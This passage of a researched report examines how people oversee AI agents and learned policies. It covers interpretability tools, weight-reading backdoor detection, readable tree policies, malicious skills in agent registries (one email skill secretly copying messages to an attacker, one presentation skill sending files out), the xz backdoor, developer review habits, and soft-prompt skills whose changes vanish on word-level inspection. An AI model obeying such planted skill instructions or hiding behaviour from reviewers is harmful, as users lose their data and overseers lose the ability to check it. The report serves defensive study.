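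The predictor worked from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in prose).

None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two models tested. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and it didn't change after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings.

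The tools usually detected both the behavior and the part of the prompt that mattered, but not the connection between them. When a change affected the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to guess the cause from concepts that appeared close together, and it could often guess just as well from the conversation alone.

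These results cast doubt on how much auditing games show about ordinary faults. When researchers implant a behavior with a narrow set of training examples, it often leaves a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong. According to Karvonen and colleagues, such simple strategies also work on the model from the game with four teams. But the cause of a natural behavior is usually something in the prompt, such as the name `max`, so nothing looks out of place.

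The fault in the refund network arose naturally rather than being implanted. When the network approves 90 dinars, its activations may look the same as they do for any other small refund.

The test also has limits. The predictors could read activations but not change them, since changing them would have come close to running the experiment. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows the highest score a predictor could achieve. All the predictors were language models, so the tools might help a human expert more or less than they helped the models.

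Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior. This raised their accuracy to about the level of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the behavior equally well, so the experiment gave no evidence that a model knows something about itself that an outsider can't learn.

### Language models that read weights

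In November 2026, several groups tested whether language models can read raw weights, which people can't. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of networks trained to play Atari video games, about 13,600 per network. Claude named the right game for three of the four networks, in 14 of 20 attempts overall. It also correctly identified all 10 untrained networks, so it wasn't inventing a purpose for every set of weights it was given.

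Claude did much worse when asked what data a network had learned from. Kundu used three small language models, trained separately on English, Python code and Japanese in Roman letters, and Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a more skeptical test of another task, likewise describes such reading as "local arithmetic plus priors". A reader that relies on what networks usually do is poorly suited to finding something unusual that somebody has hidden in one.

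*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which a language model could run its own analysis of a network's weights. When shown two tiny networks, one with a backdoor, it picked the backdoored one in all 20 pairs. When shown one network at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 with a backdoor and none of 21 clean ones. It often noticed that an output had changed, but wouldn't call this a backdoor unless it also found the trigger. Reviewers normally have one network and nothing to compare it with, so the single-network result is more relevant to their work.

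Being able to run the model seems to help a lot. The same paper cites concurrent work in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could both inspect the weights and run the model, and flagged 73% and 56%, respectively, of 114 models with a backdoor. The backdoors were of a different kind, so running the models may not explain all of the improvement. The paper also cites an experiment on small networks for medical predictions, in which GPT-6 Astra found planted relationships as well from the networks' predictions as from their weights.

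Researchers can also train a language model to look for backdoors in a network's weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) did this for toy networks, but its reader learned to recognize statistical signs that often accompany a backdoor rather than the backdoor's mechanism. It did less well on backdoors that worked through a different part of the network. Feeding in full weights also becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters, and the AuditBench models have 70 billion. Some backdoored networks provably look the same as honestly trained ones, so even a perfect reader would miss those backdoors.

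### Accounts of small game-playing networks

A complete account of how a network works would give reviewers something much closer to a program. Researchers have come closest to such an account with networks that play games.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a network plans its moves in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The account explains much of the planning, but it doesn't explain, for example, when the network switches from one box to another or why moving the player by one square can change the chosen plan. A reviewer who relied on the account would mispredict some of the network's moves.

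A correct account of one part of a network can still lead to a wrong prediction of the network's behavior. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied a chess network by converting the activations of its middle layers into moves. In some puzzles, the middle layers found the winning move, but the network played a different one. The network's look-ahead worked normally, but a learned preference for safe play in the later layers overrode it. Someone who examined only the look-ahead would have predicted that the network would play the winning move.

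For very small games, software can check every position without anyone understanding the network. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) did this with networks whose weights a language model wrote directly. Six of the ten networks were correct in every position that could arise, up to 104,399 of them in one game. Like trying every possible refund amount, this method gives certainty but becomes impossible once an agent accepts free text.

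### Turning a network into a program or tree

Instead of explaining a network, researchers can train a readable procedure to imitate it. Two projects from 2018 established the approach.

To produce the racing programs described earlier, Verma and colleagues first trained a network to drive, then searched for a program in their restricted language that gave similar outputs on a set of recorded situations. A program that drives slightly differently soon gets into situations the network never reached, such as heading for a wall. So they repeatedly let the program drive, added the new situations to the set, and recorded the network's outputs for them.

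The resulting rule for acceleration has two cases. If the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, the target engine speed is 0.44 on the simulator's scale, and otherwise it is 0.40. The cases are otherwise identical. A reader can see at once that the car slows down a little when it leaves the middle, which would be very hard to learn from the network's weights. The programs also performed better than the networks on tracks not used in training.

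Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used decision trees, with a method called VIPER. It collects situations in a similar way but gives more weight to those in which a wrong action would be costly:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's expected total reward from situation s onward. Q(s, a) is its expected total reward if it first takes action a, and the minimum is over all available actions. In the video game Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, the weight is small while the ball is far away and large when it is about to pass the paddle. The tree can then use its branches for the moments that decide the game.

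VIPER produced a decision tree with 769 nodes that played Pong perfectly. An earlier method without VIPER's weighting needed 7,967 nodes. Software took about 3 seconds per situation to check how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different move. The same check on a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four of five cases, and in the fifth it hadn't finished after an hour.

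A decision tree of 769 nodes has 384 questions and 385 answers. A person can follow one path to predict a single move, but would struggle to keep the whole tree in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees are not interpretable in the sense of simulatability, because people can't do the computations themselves.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured this trade-off on a much larger scale. They produced about 40,000 imitations of networks trained on simple control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. The imitations included decision trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. The researchers converted each one into plain Python that spelled out every multiplication and comparison. They used the time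 a computer needed to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of predicting a single decision, and the file size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

The policies ranked differently on the two measurements. Trees were quick to run because each decision follows only one path, but a small neural network could be shorter to read in full. This resembles the difference between predicting a car's next move and judging everything a specification allows, which people did far worse.

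No single form gave the best balance of simplicity and reward on every task. A small neural network did best in a game about landing a spacecraft, and a tree did best in Pong. Simpler imitations didn't always earn less reward, and in Pong the more complex ones failed to solve the game. But in Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 input values, none of the imitations reached the required score.

No human readers took part, so file size and running time are only rough substitutes for understanding, much like the readability scores for code.

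### The Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

The best example of a readable policy exposing a fault also comes from Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that work in three stages. The first identifies objects such as the ball and paddles, the second calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and the third chooses an action with a decision tree extracted by VIPER.

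When the researchers followed the tree's decisions, they found that the Pong agent mostly compared the height of its own paddle with the height of the opponent's, instead of watching the ball as a good player would. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a short delay, so the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball had a correlation above 99%. Copying the opponent's paddle therefore worked almost as well as watching the ball, and the agent's high score did not reveal the problem.

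The researchers then made the opponent invisible, although it kept playing. The agent's score fell to about the level of random play. They had also trained ordinary deep networks separately on images of the game, and these failed in the same way.

Reviewers could already examine those networks with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a decision. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. They showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but did not reveal that the agents couldn't play without it.

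The readable agent was also simple to repair. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects the tree could use and retrained the agent. It then played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

This case study doesn't measure how often reviewers catch such faults. The experts who read the tree had built the system, and they had to recognize that following the opponent was a bad strategy. The tree was readable partly because they had given it inputs with names such as "ball" and "enemy", taken from the game's memory. Someone who wants a readable tree for another task first has to choose its inputs, and might leave out the one that matters.

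### Explanation or replacement

The researchers got the idea for a test from the readable Pong agent, and the test exposed the fault in both that agent and the ordinary deep networks. The agent didn't explain those networks, because its tree came from a different one. Using a readable imitation to suggest tests is safe, but it is riskier to assume that whatever holds for the tree also holds for the network.

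Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree with 31 nodes from a network that played a simplified version of Pong. Both had perfect scores in test games. The researchers then used verification software to search for ways the tree could lose, and found that its paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network didn't make this mistake, so copying it had introduced the fault, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether the network made other mistakes.

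An imitation can also lack faults that the network has. Suppose the network contains a backdoor whose trigger occurs once in a million situations, and the tree learns from 100,000 situations. The trigger has only about a 10% chance of appearing among them. The tree would most likely lack the backdoor, and if the company kept using the network, a clean review of the tree would be falsely reassuring.

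If the company uses the tree instead of the network, the same omission helps, because the backdoor is gone without anybody having found it. The tree no longer has to match the network, so it only needs to be good enough and free of faults, and people can check and repair it directly. Bastani and colleagues fixed their tree by adding one question at the top, and the software then proved in under 5 seconds that the repaired tree never lost.

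The company may have to accept a weaker policy in return. For a simulated running robot, a VIPER tree with 9,757 nodes earned about 4% less reward than the network, and a tree of that size is hardly readable. Some researchers instead keep the network and try to make it partly readable. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) fits a small tree to each of several units in a robot's network. These trees are also imitations, so overseers would still have to check how faithfully each one matches its unit.

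A company can also avoid the question by never training a network. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, search directly for short programs that schedule jobs on factory machines. One of their programs chooses among three familiar rules, such as doing the shortest task first. It makes the choice with two conditions, and the first is:

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

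The letters stand for measurements of the factory's state, such as AM for the share of machines that are free. If all five were 0.5, the sum would be 0.235, and the program would favor the job with the most work remaining. If ST, which describes the balance of the shortest remaining tasks, rose to 0.7, the sum would fall to about −0.13, and the second condition would select the job with the fewest operations remaining. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but few people could tell from the formula when the program will switch from one rule to the other.

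All these programs and trees handle tasks with a fixed list of numerical inputs. None of the experiments tried to turn a language model into a tree, and it is unclear what questions such a tree would contain.

The refund network is small enough to convert into a decision tree. But the tree would learn from the same dollar refunds, so it might well contain only one test, whether the amount is under 100. The reviewer could then read the policy, but it would have the same gap as the code version.

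## What deployed systems and developer surveys show

In an experiment, researchers know which items are bad because they planted the faults. Nobody has a full list of the faults in the skills that people download or the code that agents write at work, so evidence from real use covers only the faults that someone has found. Its advantage is that it includes real attackers and reviewers with deadlines.

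### Malicious skills in public registries

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026 and confirmed 157 as malicious. They narrowed the collection in three steps:

1. Software searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords, and a language model checked the prose instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
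2. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and keys, with a limit of 60 seconds. In this step, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending a fake password to an outside server.
3. Two researchers independently examined the recorded behavior, code and documentation of those 762. A skill counted as malicious only if both judged it so.

Most of the other 605 were harmless tools for jobs such as security testing, which can look suspicious even when they are legitimate.

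The true number of malicious skills is higher than 157. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks the test runs had missed. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 80 missed attacks. Another 93% of the rechecked candidates contained triggers that hadn't fired within 60 seconds, and the recheck didn't establish how many of those would have done harm. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

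In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries. Their software, MalSkills, lists the sensitive operations in a skill's prose, scripts and settings, and traces how data could pass between them. A language model then judges whether the connected operations amount to an attack. MalSkills flagged 620 skills. Two researchers independently reviewed each one without running it, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 400 as malicious.

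About a third of the flags were wrong, although the 220 wrong flags were only 0.15% of the skills scanned. On a test set in which half the skills were malicious, 95% of the flags had been correct, even though the false alarm rate was much higher, at 5%. The difference is an example from a real registry of the base-rate problem described at the start.

Two other research groups have made similar counts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, scanned the skills on ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw, then ran the suspicious ones and reviewed the evidence by hand. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned three marketplaces, and two of the researchers read the flagged skills in full.

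| Study | Skills scanned | Skills that people reviewed | Confirmed malicious | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 762 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | 620 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 2,473 | 627 | 0.95% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 359 | 131 | 0.10% |

The shares differ by a factor of nearly ten, partly because the studies covered different registries at different times. A few publishers also have a large effect on the totals. Two accounts published 88% of the malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues found, and a single actor was responsible for 54% of those that Liu and colleagues found. The number of malicious skills is therefore a poor measure of the number of attackers.

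People often can't agree on whether a skill is malicious. In the study by Etteib and colleagues, two readers with three and five years of security experience classed 131 skills as malicious, 80 as tools for security research or attack and 27 as false alarms. The other 121, about a third, remained in dispute. The two reviewers who worked with Liu and colleagues agreed on 94.5% of their cases, but they also had records of what each skill did when it ran. The comparison is loose because they were sorting different skills into fewer categories. Still, evidence of behavior would plausibly settle some disagreements about intent that the text doesn't resolve.

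Outsiders can't easily check the count of 157 skills. Wang and colleagues could retrieve only 57 of them, and when they reran the published detection software on those, it detected 6. Liu and colleagues report that the registries removed all 157 after hearing about them, and treat this as independent confirmation. The removals are some support, though a registry might also remove a doubtful skill to be safe.

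### Harm in prose, in scripts and in both together

The 157 malicious skills contained 632 separate flaws. Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of these in SKILL.md files and 8.5% in executable code. The rest were in settings files and elsewhere. A reviewer who read only the scripts would have missed most of the flaws.

Some of the harm in that 84% may have come from commands for the agent to run rather than from prose, because a SKILL.md file can contain both. The most common type of flaw (25%) was downloading and running an outside program. Only about a third of the flaws belonged to the types that Liu and colleagues class as attacks through instructions.

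The figure also depends heavily on one actor, whose templated skills contained 370 of the flaws. Even if all 370 were in SKILL.md files, 162 of the other 262 flaws (62%) would also be in such files, so one attacker doesn't account for the whole pattern. But the pattern doesn't show that people find prose harder to review than code. Every skill has a SKILL.md file and scripts are optional, so attackers may just have more prose to work with.

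Some of the skills would have got past a reviewer who read only the prose or only the scripts. A calculator skill had a harmless description, but its script gave an outsider control of the user's computer. An email skill's prose instructions told the agent to send hidden copies of messages to an attacker without asking or telling the user.

In other skills, neither the instructions nor the script looks clearly wrong on its own. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations whose instructions tell the agent to run a backup script after each edit, which looks routine. The script sends whatever file it receives to an outside server, as many legitimate scripts do. A reviewer has to read both to see that the user's presentation will go to a stranger. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the theft becomes clear only when a reader connects three files: the instructions,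 the settings and a script.

Some of the "attacks" counted in these studies may never have been aimed at anyone. The presentation skill, for example, may be a researcher's demonstration, since Zhao and colleagues cite a repository with "promptinject" in its name as the source. Liu and colleagues appear to include the same skill among their 157. Etteib and colleagues suspect that many of the openly malicious skills they found were there for testing.

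Of the 157 skills, 73% did something that nobody could have inferred from their documentation. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a skill's documentation with its behavior. This requires both reading the skill and running it.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

On 1 February 2026, Koi Security discovered a coordinated campaign on ClawHub and named it ClawHavoc. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. *ClawHavoc*, a later analysis by the security company Antiy, counts at least 1,184. Different companies made the two counts, so the difference doesn't measure how fast the campaign grew.

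According to SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills*, the attackers put harmful instructions in normal-looking documentation as well as in scripts, and some of these led to the download of more malware. A careful reader could have noticed such an instruction and wondered why the skill needed a separate program. To find out, they would have had to download the program and either examine it or watch it run, because it wasn't in the package.

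Reviewing the campaign would have required less reading than the number of skills suggests. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but many were repeated uploads from large campaigns, and 100 were left after duplicates were removed. Once a reviewer recognizes one copy, software can find the identical ones. Automatic checks are less dependable with new material, since Wang and colleagues later confirmed 230 malicious skills on ClawHub even though the registry was already scanning uploads.

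Removing malicious skills seems to work better than keeping them out of the registry in the first place. By July 2026, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues had confirmed in an April snapshot were still identifiable in the registry. But anyone who installed one of the others before it was removed may still have had it.

### The xz Utils backdoor

In late February 2024, a new version of xz Utils, a set of file compression tools, came out with a backdoor that could compromise SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote Linux computer. The engineer Andres Freund reported it to a security mailing list on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). He had noticed that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time on some installations of Debian, a version of Linux, and that a tool that checks how programs use memory was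 reporting errors. He traced these symptoms to xz.

Reading the public source code would probably not have caught the backdoor. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), nothing in the repository looked wrong, because part of the backdoor was only in the packaged releases that people install. Skill reviewers face the same risk if they approve one copy of a skill and the agent loads another.

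Freund caught the backdoor by watching the software's behavior, but this involved some luck. If the backdoor hadn't slowed logins or caused errors, Freund might have had no reason to investigate. Logins can also be slow for many innocent reasons, so Freund still had to examine the software to find out what was wrong.

A clue like this would be easier to miss with prose instructions. A program normally takes about the same time to do the same job, so a slow login stands out. An agent following a prose skill may take different steps each time even when nothing is wrong, so its user might dismiss an odd run as normal variation.

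### How developers say they review agents' work

These cases concern software from strangers, but developers also have to review the code their own agents produce. In a November study, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 202 who answered the question, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate. In a separate question about difficulties, 51% said it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% had trouble with large changes or changes to several files. Only 2% said reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging.

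Just over half of the developers (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. But agents also read files, run commands and connect to the internet while they work, and these actions may leave no trace in the code. Among the careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

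This gap matters most for prose skills. If an email skill tells an agent to copy messages to a stranger, the agent can obey without writing any code, so even a perfect code review would miss the problem. Someone would have to examine the agent's actions to catch it, and only 20% of the developers reported logging or auditing them.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not aware of one. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. That adjustment matters because people who use agents more may both hear about more problems and get used to approving requests. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, developers found many more flaws when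 they were told to look for security problems in the code in front of them. General awareness may be too vague to have the same effect.

The survey's percentages may not apply to developers in general, because the researchers recruited volunteers through social media, referrals and a paid research platform. They also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, including 251 that people had completed too quickly. The answers are self-reported, so developers may remember their reviews as more careful than they were, and they cannot report how many faults they failed to notice.

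### Records of real code reviews

Project records don't rely on developers' memory. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers suggested but only 16.6% of those from AI reviewers.

AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions, however, compared with 25,673 from people. Multiplying these by the adoption rates gives about 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people. Developers therefore had to sort through about six AI suggestions for each one they adopted, compared with fewer than two from human reviewers.

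Adoption is a poor measure of whether a suggestion was right. A developer may ignore a correct warning or accept a harmless change in wording. About 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment, with no visible reply. The records can't show whether the developer considered the comment and rejected it or never read it.

Developers seem to have become less willing to accept agents' work without reviewing it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones.

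But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, nobody examined the change except the person who had asked the agent to write the code. If that person counts as an independent reviewer, agents' code gets more independent review than human code, and if not, it gets less. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. So more pull requests may be getting a human review while each review becomes less thorough, but these records aren't enough to tell.

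### A healthcare platform whose code nobody fully read

Some people who use agents can't review the code at all. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, October 2026) describes a healthcare business platform run by an operator with no formal training in software engineering. Coding agents wrote the software, which handled tasks such as scheduling and payroll. The study draws on two interviews with the operator and six months of project records.

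The operator controlled the agents mainly by limiting what they could do and deciding what went live. The agents had no access to real data, and she approved the plan for each feature before an agent built it. Automated tests and a separate reviewing agent then checked the change, and she tried it herself on a private copy of the platform before deciding whether to release it.

After a failure, she also had the agents add a check for it where appropriate, then recreate the failure to confirm that the check would catch it. Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with published security standards and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items.

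This approach worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. It worked less well for things she could learn about only from other software:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks had crashed and the other 90 had passed, such a report would have shown 100%.
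- A monitor mistook a long but legitimate job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

The shop could use the same approach for its refund rule. A manager who can't read Python could submit a refund request for 90 dinars to a private copy of the system and see the agent approve it, but only if the manager thought to test a request in dinars.

The case shows that someone can run a working platform without reading its code, but not that doing so is safe. Ferris and Bonilla had no similar project with full code review for comparison, and they don't claim that the platform was secure or had fewer defects. The agents that wrote the code and those that reviewed it used models from the same family, so they may have missed the same problems.

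### Cases that nobody found

The registry counts include only the malicious skills that somebody caught. If a detection method catches crude attacks and misses subtle ones, the counts will make attackers look cruder than they are. Freund found the xz backdoor because it slowed logins, and nobody knows how many similar backdoors, if any, have gone unnoticed because they caused no such delay.

Etteib and colleagues used a language model to search for malicious skills in two ways. In one search, the model read each skill in full. In the other, it read only the five passages to which a smaller model had given the most attention. The full reading found 81 of the 131 confirmed malicious skills, the selected passages led to 109, and 59 turned up in both searches. These counts allow a rough estimate of how many malicious skills both searches missed.

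The selected passages led to 59 of the 81 malicious skills that the full reading found, or 73%. If they also led to 73% of all the malicious skills, there were about 150 in total, including about 19 that neither search found. The real total is probably higher, because the same model made the final judgment in both searches and would tend to misjudge the same skills. The estimate also leaves out the 121 disputed cases.

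The model found 83% of the 82 skills disguised as harmless tools when it read only the selected passages, but 45% when it read everything. Etteib and colleagues think that pages of harmless documentation made the dangerous part harder to pick out. AI code reviewers similarly caught fewer planted faults when they also had to read unrelated changes.

The registry studies also provide almost no evidence about learned policies. The four research groups searched public registries, which mostly hold packages of prose, scripts and settings. Liu and colleagues explicitly excluded attacks on the underlying language model, and their collection didn't cover skills that companies keep private. The lack of malicious learned policies in these counts is therefore no evidence that such policies are rare. Researchers would have to look for them in collections of downloadable models and inside companies.

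## Whether oversight should restrict the forms agents may use

People inspect some forms of procedure much better than others, so a company, a skill registry or a government could ban the forms that people inspect badly. The obvious ones to ban are those that store a procedure as trained numbers. Some researchers want people to be able to read the procedures behind high-stakes decisions, while others think test results matter more. Latent skills store a procedure in trained vectors or small weight changes, and their developers have evidence that they sometimes work better than text. A company could allow latent skills that pass an audit.

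### The argument for readable procedures

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She objected to the common practice of using an opaque model and then building a simpler one to explain it. The explanation can't match the opaque model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the opaque model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

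Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, proprietary software that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. She and her colleagues found a list of three if-then rules, using only age, sex and number of past offenses, that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. She proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well. She also proposed a milder rule, under which anyone offering an opaque model would have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

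Readable procedures are also easier to maintain. To raise the refund limit from $100 to $150, the shop edits one number in the text or code, whereas a learned policy needs new training and new tests. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, rates external stores such as text files highest for tracing where an item came from and for recording deletions, and rates model weights lowest for auditability and deletion. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements.

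By Rudin's standard, the shop has no good reason to use a learned policy for its refund limit. Her argument is harder to apply to a whole agent. She was writing mainly about structured data with meaningful fields, such as a defendant's age, and nobody has a short list of rules for understanding a customer's email. An agent that reads prose needs a large learned policy, so banning all learned policies would ban such agents.

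### A readable program in Google's data centers

Google DeepMind's 2025 report on AlphaEvolve explains why the company chose code over a learned policy when it looked for a better way to schedule work in Google's data centers. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, software scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes.

Google's scheduler decides which machine runs each job. A machine that has free memory but no free processor capacity can't accept another job, so its memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve produced a function of a few lines that scores each machine by comparing its free processor capacity and memory with what the job needs. DeepMind tested the function in a simulator on past workloads and then on more recent ones before Google put it into use. The function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing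 resources.

The alternative was a network trained by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. According to the report, DeepMind preferred the program because it performed better and had advantages in "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". These are good reasons when so much else depends on the system, because engineers repairing a scheduler can work with five lines of code much more easily than with a network.

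But the readable option also performed better, so the choice doesn't show what DeepMind would have done if the network had saved twice as much. An engineer can see from the function that only two resources affect the score, but can't work out the 0.7% saving from it. DeepMind needed a simulator and measurements after deployment for that.

### Judging by tests and outcomes

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that people should no longer be required to read routine code changes. According to the paper, human reviewers mostly correct style and ask about intent, and they often miss deep logical errors. Developers at large organizations still spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on reviews. An AI agent can read the whole project, run the tests, fix a fault and rerun the tests.

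Monperrus is especially critical of having agents write the code while people remain the mandatory reviewers. As the agents' output grows without a matching increase in reviewers, people start to approve changes because the code looks plausible and the tests pass. The developers who let an agent's sabotage into their online shop did much the same. There is a real risk that, under a rule requiring human review, people would approve code they had barely read.

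Monperrus would still keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. A rule that pays out money could well count as high-risk, so a person might still have to approve the refund function.

The paper argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment. It acknowledges that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and proposes requiring several independent agents to agree. This should help, but AI reviewers in the experiments on planted memory faults tended to miss the same faults, so a third or fourth reviewer adds less protection than one might expect.

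Testing also requires somebody to think of the right cases, and an AI reviewer without information about the shop's customers in Kuwait has no particular reason to try dinars. The argument is stronger for code than for prose, because prose needs repeated tests.

### How SoftSkill turns text into vectors

A ban on latent skills would cost something only if they did a job better than text or code. The best evidence that they sometimes do comes from Tao, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *SOFTSKILL*. Their method starts with an ordinary text skill and works like this:

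1. A language model represents every token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The method takes the embeddings of the first 32 tokens of the skill, p₀.
2. The model works through training examples with known answers. After each batch, software adjusts the 32 lists slightly to make the right answers more likely. The result is p = p₀ + Δp, where Δp is the total adjustment. The model's own weights stay the same.
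3. The researchers test several versions on tasks that they kept out of training, and save the best one.
4. When the agent runs, the 32 vectors go into the prompt in place of the skill's text.

Tao and colleagues compared the vectors with text skills that another method had optimized. The figures below are success rates. The first three tasks used a 4-billion-parameter model and 32 vectors, and the other three used a 35-billion-parameter model and different numbers of vectors.

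| Task | No skill | Text skill | SoftSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (questions about retrieved text) | 68.1% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| LiveMath (mathematics problems) | 22.4% | 52.0% | 64.5% |
| DocVQA (questions about images of documents) | 86.9% | 89.0% | 88.2% |
| OfficeQA (searches of office documents) | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.8% |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet work) | 39.6% | 52.5% | 28.2% |
| ALFWorld (household jobs in a text game) | 57.5% | 79.1% | 71.6% |

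SoftSkill scored 4.5 percentage points higher than text skills on SearchQA and 12.5 points higher on LiveMath. It replaced text skills of 2,035 and 671 tokens respectively, so each call takes less compute. The LiveMath test had only 124 questions, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

On spreadsheets, the vectors did worse than no skill. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Soft Skill Adaptation via Behavioral Localization in Tool-Using Agents*, got a similar result with their own setup, where success rates were 30.4% with SoftSkill, 34.6% with no skill and 42.1% with text. They then trained the vectors mainly on the 10% of positions where the text skill had the most useful effect, which raised success to 36.8%. Vectors trained for individual tasks reached 57.4%, compared with 52.5% for text, a difference of only three tasks out of 61. They also warn that such vectors can bring unexpected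 changes in behavior along with the skill.

So a ban would reduce accuracy on some tasks and might prevent a loss of accuracy on others. None of these tests used a leading model, which might gain less from the vectors because it already follows text well. The shop would lose nothing by keeping its refund rule as text, because the rule is already only one sentence long.

One of the SoftSkill experiments casts doubt on inspecting the vectors by translating them back into words. On ALFWorld, Tao and colleagues trained a longer skill of 2,806 vectors for the small model, and its wins rose from 44 to 91 out of 134 games. Yet the word closest to each vector was the same after training as before, so a reviewer who translated every vector into its closest word would have read the original skill. When the researchers replaced the trained vectors with the embeddings of those closest words, the model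 won the same 44 games as at the start.

The change was deliberate and beneficial, but it consisted entirely of small shifts that the translation into words leaves out. A reviewer reading only the words couldn't have told it from a harmful change.

### What LatentSkill offers and what it means by inspection

*LatentSkill* (2026) describes a method that puts the skill into the weights. A separate network, the compiler, reads the skill's text and produces an adapter, a set of small changes to the language model's weights. For each weight matrix W that it changes, the new matrix is:

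W′ = W + (α/r)BA

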